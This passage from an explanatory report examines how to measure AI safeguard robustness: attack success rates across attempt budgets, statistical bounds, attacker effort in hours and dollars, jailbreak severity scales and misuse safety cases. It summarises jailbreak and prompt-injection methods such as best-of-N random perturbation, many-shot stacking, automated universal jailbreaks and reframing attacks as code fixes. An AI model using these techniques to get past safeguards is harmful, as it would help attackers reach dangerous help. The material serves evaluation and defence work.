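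Rando and colleagues add that companies often update their models without notice, so a published result may describe a system that no longer exists. They also note an opposing view, that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images because the forbidden behaviour should not occur in any context. That would make the goal easier to state, but a tester would still have to decide whether a particular page of chemistry is dangerous. Prompt injection is easier to score when the goal is an action, such as sending a file. Even so, Nasr and colleagues found that the automatic check in their competition was sometimes wrong, and they used human judges to settle appeals.

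The other choice is whether to report the attack success rate as a share of attempts or a share of tasks, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.5 model with improved safeguards, compared with 8.0% for the model alone. If there were 30 environments, for example, 1.4% would be 42 successes in 3,000 attempts. The rate would be the same whether the attacker broke one environment 42 times or broke all 30 at least once.

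Results from the human competition show the same gap. Only about 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, but an attacker who can keep submitting needs only one success. The success rate per submission helps the company judge the risk from a single malicious email, but for a persistent attacker the relevant figure is the share of tasks broken within a stated number of attempts.

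### Whether to limit the attacker's computation

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation without trying to minimise it, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that some defences are secure only because breaking them takes too much computation, as with encryption, but they distinguish these from a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

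*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers in the name of security should give at least one convincing example of a system and an attacker to which the rules apply. By that standard, assuming that an attacker has unlimited computation needs as much justification as assuming that an attacker can change pixels by at most 8 levels.

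Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose comparing attacks at equal compute, measured in arithmetic operations, and requiring the prompts to look like ordinary text. A filter checks how common each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a collection of a trillion tokens, with a threshold set so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. The filter stopped the standard versions of the strongest attacks, which produce gibberish. The researchers then adapted those attacks to choose more common pairs. The best one, a random search over tokens, still succeeded on an average of 82% of harmful requests across ten models, compared with 89% without the filter.

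They could have used the attacked model itself to judge whether a prompt looks natural. They decided against it partly because each attempt would require much more compute, so a model might seem robust only because testers lacked the compute to attack it properly. They agree with Nasr and colleagues on this point.

The disagreement is mostly about what the test is for. A developer who claims that a defence works should let the attack run without an artificial limit, while one who claims that breaking it takes more effort than a certain kind of attacker can make needs to know how much effort each successful attack took. One test can serve both purposes if the testers leave the attack unrestricted and record the effort it took to succeed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also gives a reason for testing that has nothing to do with attackers, which is to measure how differently machines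 and people make decisions. Limiting that test to a realistic budget would be a mistake because it would hide some of the differences.

### No successes in 3,000 attempts

Suppose that the company's testers send 3,000 emails and the assistant never sends out the file. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

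$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 0.1%. At any higher rate, at least one attempt would have succeeded in more than 95% of such tests.

A rate of 0.1% may be good enough against an occasional attack. But if attackers make 660,000 attempts over the product's life, the number of submissions assumed earlier for the road-sign classifier, the bound still allows 660 successes. The company might want the expected number of successes to be at most 0.01. The rate would then have to be below about 1 in 66 million, and showing this with the same confidence would take

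$$n \approx 3 \times \frac{660{,}000}{0.01} = 198 \text{ million}$$

attempts without a single success. A test can be large and careful and still fall far short of the attack traffic it is meant to predict.

The bound also assumes that the judge recognises every successful attack. If it recognises only 80% of them, the upper bound on the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Researchers often estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data, but this method fails when no attack has succeeded. Every new sample then contains no successes either, so the resulting interval is 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, avoids this problem by giving an exact upper bound of 3.6% where its tests found no successes. That is the bound for 100 attempts when the 5% error is split between the two ends of the interval. The one-sided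 formula above gives 3.0%.

In 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody succeeded (Willison, 2026). If the attempts had been independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt would be 0.05%. Willison sees the result as a sign that developers have made prompt injection much harder, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

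His caution is reasonable, because the participants averaged three attempts each. In the AgentDojo experiments, the search attack typically needed 13 to 110 queries to succeed for the first time, depending on the model and the defence. Dziemian (2026) reports that in a larger competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, or almost 600 per person, and no model was immune.

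In the second result, for the later model Claude Opus 5, no attack on the model's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will meet, the upper bound on successful attacks would be 2.3% of situations. This is a good result, but "solved" is too strong a word. In a more general Gray Swan test in the same article, attackers succeeded against the same model 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

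### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula works for a process that stays the same, such as a factory that makes 0.1% of its bulbs faulty, but an attacker changes the process in response to each failure. In the table of defences, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The AgentDojo test used 80 combinations of user task and attacker's task, so for the undefended model the formula gives an upper bound of about 4%. The adaptive search then succeeded on 75%. The 4% bound was correct only for further attacks of the fixed kind.

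A long run of failures may even be the start of a successful attack. When Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker against Data Sentinel, it began with simple texts that failed every time. Midway through, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. A tester who stopped before then would have recorded no successful attack.

Attempts can also be too similar to each other. Suppose the 3,000 emails are 100 trivial variations on each of 30 ideas, and each idea either always works or never does. The test then contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. A similar problem arises if a developer trains the model on the attacks that worked and then repeats the same test, because the model may have learned little beyond those attacks.

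The number of successes after release does not follow the formula either. Under the formula, a rate of 0.1% means about one success in every thousand attempts. But an attacker who finds an email that works reliably can send it to thousands of assistants, so there may be no successes for months and then a great many in one day.

A null result is still useful. If skilled testers who knew the defence tried several methods and failed, an attacker with the same skills and a similar budget would probably fail too. This is a judgement about people and methods, and the 0.1% figure does not measure its reliability.

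### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers now publish attack success rates for several budgets in their system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. The table gives prompt injection figures from three such sets of results, as reported by The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*), VentureBeat and Schneier (2026, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The last column extrapolates from the single-attempt rate, assuming that all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

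| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | Several attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10; 63% in 100 | 38% in 10; 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier) | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7% in 15 |
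| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (Schneier) | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% in 15 |

Attack success rates rise steeply with the number of attempts, so a single-attempt rate alone is misleading. But they rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent, because some targets are much easier to break than others. The attacker breaks the easy ones early and uses the remaining attempts on the hard ones.

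On the benchmark that Schneier describes, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.6% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between rows of the table are less reliable because the tests use different attacks and tasks. Results for the same model also vary greatly with the setting. Added safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 from the 78.6% in the table to 57.1%, and in a restricted coding environment the model resisted all 200 attempts. It also withstood 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's challenge.

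Few other developers have published comparable figures. According to a later VentureBeat article, OpenAI gave only one robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, measured against known attacks, and Google and Meta gave no figure in their system cards. OpenAI's previous model had scored 0.998. A reader cannot place such a score on a curve of attack success against number of attempts without knowing how many attempts were made and whether the attacks were adaptive.

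### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

A tester who can afford 1,000 attempts may want to know what an attacker could do with 10,000. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied this with a very simple attack. It sends the same harmful request again and again with random changes, such as shuffled letters or odd capitals, until one version gets a harmful answer. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of 2024, it broke 41% of 159 requests within 100 samples and 78% within 10,000. For many models, the share of requests broken within $N$ samples, $S(N)$, roughly followed a power law:

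$$-\ln S(N) = a N^{-b}.$$

A curve of this shape through the two Claude figures has $b \approx 0.28$ and would reach about 88% at 100,000 samples. Hughes and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to the first 1,000 samples and predicting the final results, at up to 10,000 samples. The predictions were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points across text, image and audio attacks. They were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break, which made those models look safer than they were.

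The curve rises slowly because it averages over easy and hard requests. For a single request where each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. The average of these probabilities across requests shrinks much more slowly, for the same reason as in the system cards.

Studies from 2026 dispute the exact form of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law. Earlier work had reported that the curve changes at very large $N$, where success approaches 100% exponentially. *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this change may only reflect the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on all but the hardest of 159 requests, the curve shows only how many attempts that last request takes.

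Feng and colleagues (2026) assume instead that the success probabilities of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This gives

$$S(N) = 1 - \frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the Beta function. When *Depth, Not Breadth* applied the formula to its own data, it had to add a group of requests that never succeed, since many had survived all 100 attempts. The fit was still poor. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others broke only rarely, which a single Beta distribution cannot represent.

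Extrapolation is least reliable for the targets that never break in testing, because a curve fitted to 100 attempts cannot show whether they are unbreakable or just break very rarely. If, purely for illustration, 37% of targets can never be broken and each attempt on the others succeeds with probability 7.5%, the success rates are 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred, almost exactly the published figures for Claude Opus 4.5. If the resistant 37% instead break once in every 100,000 attempts, those three figures barely change, but the success rate at 660,000 attempts rises from 63% to more than 99.9%.

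#### Measuring probabilities instead of counting successes

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from each failed attempt. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so a prompt that it refuses once may still have a small probability of getting a harmful answer on another try. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can often calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

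The method measures this probability for each prompt in a test set and looks at the ten highest. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks as a power of $n$, so each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by about the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 prompt has a probability of 1 in a million and the one-in-1,000 prompt has 1 in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the one-in-10,000 prompt has a probability of about 0.2%, and the one-in-100,000 prompt has about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts would thus predict a serious weakness at a larger scale, even if nothing went wrong during the test.

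The forecasts were tested on Claude models from 2024, with automatically written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The predicted risk of the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. These errors are large for anyone who needs a precise figure, but a developer can use the method as a warning that a clean test result will not last. The method is sensitive to chance because it depends on ten prompts. It also assumes that prompts after release come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

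Software testers who feed a program random inputs also have to decide when to stop, and they can use the Good–Turing estimate. If $f_1$ kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about $f_1/n$. For example, if 10,000 emails to the company's assistant produced 40 kinds of mistake and 12 of them appeared only once, the estimate is 0.12%, or about one new kind in the next 800 emails. Testers can also count minor mistakes, such as the assistant drafting the forbidden message without sending it, so the estimate can show that testing is unfinished even when no attack has fully succeeded. If nothing has gone wrong, the estimate is zero, and the upper bound of $3/n$ is more informative.

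The Good–Turing estimate also requires the next attempts to resemble the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues showed that an attacker can violate this condition by adding a second technique. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they needed about 6,000 samples to break 74% of requests with random changes alone. When they also filled the prompt with many examples of a model complying, a known technique, they needed only 274. A forecast based on the original curve would have overestimated the number of samples needed by a factor of about 22.

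## Deciding how much attacker effort is enough

Suppose a developer learns from testing that an expert needs seven hours to break its chatbot's safeguards. That would deter most pranksters, but not a criminal group with months to spare. The developer has to decide which attackers the safeguards should stop, and then estimate whether those attackers would give up before succeeding.

### Hours of expert time

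The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures effort mainly by how long the institute's own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. A tester broke the older model in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack. Breaking the newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute's testers have so far broken every system they have tested, so these figures measure how long safeguards delay an expert.

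The table adds two comparisons from the December 2025 talk by Davies.

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | about 10 minutes for other harmful requests | about 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

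Most of the variation in how hard models are to break comes from how much their developers have invested in defences, and that investment has concentrated on biological misuse. More capable models are not much harder to break. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A model can even become easier to attack as it improves, if it can interpret a language or code that the weaker program monitoring it cannot.

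In 2026 the institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Six hours is much longer than the 10 minutes Davies reported for requests outside biology. The difference may reflect better cyber safeguards, but the model was also different, and the testers' methods probably were too.

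Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. One problem is that it counts only the time testers spend on a particular model, not the years they have spent learning the craft and building tools. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes testers who, when a chatbot refused a request, used a program to send it thousands of prompts. An hour of their time achieves far more than an hour of someone typing. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

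Another problem is that attacker time is measured only until the model complies. The AI Security Institute cautions that compliance may not indicate risk, because the model's answer may be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

### Money, attempts and machine labour

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures effort in dollars. Its July 2026 announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, describes a test of four leading models. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

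| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

If FAR.AI spent $14,200 on its unsuccessful search, "above" is too strong. If each dollar had the same chance of success, the earlier rule for runs of failed attempts gives a lower bound of only about $4,700 on the average cost, at 95% confidence. That is still about 80 times the figure for Grok 4.5.

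FAR.AI states that the two models it found no jailbreaks for have not been certified secure, and that it left out more complex and expensive attacks. The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are a rough measure of difficulty, not a market price.

For prompt injection, the number of attempts is often the more useful measure of effort, because an attacker may get only a few chances before the victim notices. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's finding that attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

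Skill is harder to measure, and AI may be making it cheaper. The AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

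The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* notes that the simulated network had no human defenders. The task was also to break into computers, not to jailbreak a model, so a chatbot developer can't use the result to estimate how much effort a jailbreak would take. But the result shows how quickly an estimate of attacker effort can go out of date. The NCSC responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

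### What the next attacker pays

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against some of the best-defended systems. One target, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, had been fully broken only once in more than 3,700 hours of human testing. The institute needed months to develop the attack, but running it took 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

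The cost to an attacker depends on how much of this work somebody else has already done.

| What the attacker starts with | What remains to be spent |
|---|---|
| No knowledge of the attack | Months of expert research |
| A description and the inventors' help | Several weeks, for a researcher at a leading AI company |
| A working program | About $330 and 660,000 queries |
| The finished jailbreak | Almost nothing, until it stops working |

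The last row is an inference, and the other figures come from the institute. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so the $330 leaves out the large expense of replacing banned accounts, which an ordinary attacker would probably have to keep doing. The institute published neither the program nor the finished jailbreaks and withheld some details of the method, which keeps other attackers nearer the top of the table.

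If an attack costs $F$ to develop and $m$ to run, and $n$ attackers share the cost of development, each pays

$$\frac{F}{n} + m.$$

If developing an attack costs, say, $100,000 in salaries, a lone attacker pays $100,330, but each member of a group of 1,000 splitting that cost pays $430. If the developer publishes the attack for free, everyone else pays $330 or less.

A developer who reports that a defence withstood 3,700 hours of testing is describing the effort needed to find the first successful attack. That figure matters much less if attackers trade or publish what they find than if each works alone. The institute notes that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with less time and smaller query budgets. These attackers are unlikely to invent an attack like this one, but they might be able to use a jailbreak that someone else has developed.

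### How older fields set a level

Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, rates safes by how long they withstand skilled testers with specified tools. A TL-15 safe resists common hand and power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe for 30. A TXTL-60 safe resists tools, cutting torches and explosives for an hour. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe.

A safe only has to hold until the police arrive. If an alarm brings them in ten minutes, fifteen minutes of resistance is enough, so the owner can choose the safe's rating based on the response time. Similarly, seven hours of resistance is useful to a chatbot developer who would notice the attack within that time, but much less useful to one who would take a month to notice.

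Cryptographers can choose a margin so large that they hardly need to consider who the attacker is. Trying every 128-bit key takes $2^{128}$ attempts, which would take a machine making a billion billion attempts per second about ten trillion years. Each additional bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The automated jailbreak used 660,000 queries, which is only about $2^{19}$. No known safeguard for language models lets a developer double an attacker's work with so little extra effort. Cryptographic margins also depend on the best known attack, and a better method can reduce them suddenly.

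Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, comes closest to what a chatbot developer needs because it combines several kinds of effort in one score. The 2017 version of its evaluation method gives points for the time an attack takes and for the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it and equipment. An attack that takes up to a week gets 1 point for time, and one that takes up to two months gets 7. A layman gets 0 points for expertise and an expert gets 6. A week of an expert's work therefore scores the same as two months of a layman's, if the other factors are equal.

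The table shows scores for the institute's automated attack, first for its inventors and then for someone who has obtained the working program. The scores are illustrative and based on an assumed development time of four months.

| Factor | Inventors | Someone with the program |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13 (up to four months) | 1 (up to a week) |
| Expertise | 6 (expert) | 3 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 0 (public) |
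| Opportunity | 4 (moderate) | 4 (moderate) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| Total | 23 | 8 |

Under the scheme, an attack that scores 20 to 24 points requires an attacker of "high" potential, while one that scores up to 9 requires only "basic" potential. If the developer had promised to resist attackers of "moderate" potential, whose range ends at 19, the attack would not have broken that promise until the program leaked and people other than its inventors could use it. Smart card evaluators handle this by scoring the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it.

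A committee used its judgement to decide how many points time, skill and equipment each add to an attack's score. The scores make different products comparable, but they don't measure how many people are able and willing to carry out a 23-point attack.

In a 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, the American research institute RAND sorts attackers' operations into five classes. The weakest involves one person with general security skills, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest involves about 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer can name the class it intends to resist, so readers can see which attackers it has left out. The classes describe thieves who break into a company's computers, so a developer would have to adapt them to people who misuse a chatbot through its ordinary interface.

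### Rating a jailbreak by what it unlocks

Attackers weigh effort against gain, and a jailbreak can yield little whether it is difficult or easy. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards that covers both factors. Two of its four measures cover gain, based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and how many different tasks it works on. The other two cover the effort of obtaining the technique and the effort of turning it into an attack once the attacker knows it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find gets the lowest score for discoverability, and one that is already public gets the highest.

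Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero overall today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A dispute over one of Anthropic's models shows why developers wanted a common scale. Amazon found it could get past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix code, according to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. The jailbreak took almost no effort, but less capable models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws in the code. Techzine therefore considers the jailbreak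 minor, though it admits it knows little about the details.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, later released a similar scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the scale gives four scores from 0 to 3.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
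| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual steering by an expert | A novice can start an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Publishing a jailbreak that was hard to discover can raise its ease-of-discovery score from 0 to 3, even though neither the model nor the jailbreak has changed. The Forum will accept comments until 21 December 2026, as Business Standard's *Explained* also reports, and advises against relying on the scale before then.

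Both scales rate known jailbreaks, so a developer can use them to decide which ones to fix first, but not to determine whether a model that nobody has yet broken is safe enough to release.

### A safety case built on measured effort

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at the AI Security Institute, presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant raises expected harm by no more than a threshold $T$.

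The argument concerns novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that a serious attempt takes a novice more than two weeks. The developer then measures effort as follows.

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get the requests answered, in any order and by any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.
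3. The developer plots the number of requests answered against the time each tester spent evading the safeguards.
4. It adds the time that account bans would cost an attacker, which a separate test estimates, and extends the curves beyond the tested period.

The testers have to be at least as capable as the novices they stand in for. Clymer and co-authors recommend paying them large sums for success, giving them access to everything a novice could find or buy, and choosing people who own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay a release.

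The next step converts time into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts per year and $D$ the expected damage if one succeeds. Let $f_T(t)$ be the probability density of the time that novices are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ the chance that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The expected damage per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt.$$

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds, and it must stay below $T$.

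In the formula, safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose a plan requires answers to 200 requests and a novice can use 10 answers a day. Without safeguards this takes 20 days, after which the plan has a 10% chance of success. If evading the safeguards for all 200 requests takes another 40 days, the novice reaches the same 10% chance only on day 60. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only one in twenty for 60, the safeguards stop most of those who would otherwise have finished.

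A single seven-hour search would have a much smaller effect. The shortest serious attempt takes two weeks of full-time work, or about 80 hours, so spending seven hours to find a reusable jailbreak would lengthen it by less than a tenth. A novice willing to spend weeks on a plan is unlikely to give up over that. The safeguards protect against such a person only if novices take much longer than experts to find a jailbreak, or if each jailbreak stops working before the attacker has all the answers. The institute's seven-hour result is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards would stop committed attackers, although it may be good evidence that they would stop casual ones.

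#### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues also simulated the release of a universal jailbreak during deployment. With their example settings, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because the novices still needed time to carry out their plans. A developer who restores the safeguards or restricts access within one month would therefore act before the risk crosses the threshold. The three-month figure comes from assumed settings rather than data about real attackers.

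The calculation works only for attacks that take a long time to cause harm. If an attacker can cause great harm within days, or with a handful of requests, the developer has no time to respond. Clymer and co-authors leave such threats an open question.

They call the uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and state that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose conservative versions of all of them. Much of the evidence in the finished safety case is expert assessment, including the estimates of the number of attempts and the damage from each success. Careful red-teaming can't make up for a poor guess about how many people would try. But a critic can see from the formula which number to dispute, which they couldn't do if told only that a model resisted seven hours of attack.

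### An assumed case

A simpler calculation, using invented figures, shows which of these numbers matter most. Suppose 100 people a year want to misuse a chatbot, and 30% of them would persist for more than 10 minutes but only 2% for more than seven hours. Everyone who persists long enough breaks the safeguards, and one in 1,000 of them goes on to cause serious harm.

| Effort needed to break the safeguards | People who succeed each year | Expected harms per year |
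|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 30 | 0.03, or one in about 33 years |
| 7 hours | 2 | 0.002, or one in 500 years |
| Almost none, because someone has published the attack | 100 | 0.1, or one in 10 years |

Raising the required effort from 10 minutes to seven hours reduces the expected harm by a factor of 15. Publication multiplies it by 50, which leaves it higher than it was when the attack took 10 minutes. If $q$ is the chance that an attack is public throughout a given year, the expected harm is

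$$0.002\,(1-q) + 0.1\,q.$$

Once $q$ exceeds about 2%, published attacks account for more than half of the total. A developer would then gain more by making publication rarer or shortening its effects than by raising the required attacker effort from seven hours to fourteen. If an attack became public but worked for only one month, the expected harm for that year would be about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

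The calculation also treats the chatbot as the only one available. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's account of its own results, argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest models that attackers can reach. If a rival model were equally useful and took only 10 minutes to break, the 28 people who gave up on the safer chatbot could switch to it. The expected harm to the public would stay at 0.03 a year, although the safer chatbot's share would fall to 0.002. A developer's extra safeguards therefore help most when its model can do something that easier targets cannot.

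### What codes and company frameworks require

Developers may sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories with the most capable models commit to define in advance which risks they will accept, and to use safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The Code does not specify how many hours or dollars of attacker effort those safeguards must withstand. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of a framework a developer might adopt, based mainly on that chapter. The example leaves space for the developer's criteria for accepting risk, evidence that its safeguards work, and the role of external assessors, but the developer still has to set the level of attacker effort.

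Companies' own frameworks are more specific about when a model needs safeguards than about how strong those safeguards must be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a developer sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to give serious help with a cyber attack, and tests whether a model has reached it. If it has, the developer adds safeguards before release. Every Forum member has published a framework that covers advanced cyber threats, but the Forum admits that setting the thresholds can be difficult.

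The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists two further tasks that the industry body's members were still working on: finding empirical methods for checking that safeguards work, and determining which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable. The Forum is right to say that the trade-offs require public discussion, because measuring attacker effort cannot settle how much risk other people should bear.

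Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for safety cases showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", a phrase that does not specify how much risk is acceptable. A developer can argue either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that safeguards prevent attackers from using it. Measurements of attacker effort matter only to the second argument.

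FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is more concrete, because it defines attacks that a leading model should withstand. FAR.AI chose attacks that are already public and that other developers defend against, so a model that fails is plainly less protected than it could be. Passing is a reasonable minimum, but the model may still fail against attacks that take more effort. A developer who expects more determined attackers needs a stricter standard.

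### Rare catastrophes

The main objection to all these calculations is that the harms people worry about most are too rare to estimate. In the assumed case, the developer needs to know that only one successful attacker in 1,000 causes serious harm. With two successful attackers a year, ten years without harm would show, at 95% confidence, only that the share of them who cause serious harm is below about 14%. Confirming a share below one in 1,000 would take about 1,500 years without harm.

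The problem is worse when the harm is large. If the harm were an epidemic that killed a million people, a rate of 0.002 a year would mean 2,000 expected deaths a year. A tenfold error in the assumed share, which nobody could detect from experience, would change that to 200 or 20,000. A developer who reports 2,000 is mostly reporting what its experts believe.

This objection is a good reason to reject the claim that a model is safe because its expected harm is 0.002, but it is weaker against comparisons between safeguards. In the assumed case, seven-hour safeguards reduce expected harm by a factor of 15 compared with 10-minute ones, whether one successful attacker in 1,000 causes harm or one in ten. This assumes that people who persist for seven hours are no more dangerous than those who persist for 10 minutes. That is doubtful, since the most persistent attackers may also be the most capable,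 so the true reduction could be well below a factor of 15.

Developers can therefore use measurements of attacker effort to choose between safeguards with some confidence, but not to justify releasing a model whose misuse could kill a million people. To justify that release, they need an argument that does not depend on attackers giving up, for example that the model cannot provide the dangerous help, or that only vetted users can access it.

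The AI Security Institute's trends report offers a more modest standard for everyone else. It describes safeguards as unable to prevent all misuse but useful because they create an "adaptation buffer", the period between defenders learning of a dangerous capability and attackers being able to use it in practice. By this standard, safeguards are strong enough if they hold until defenders have prepared, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

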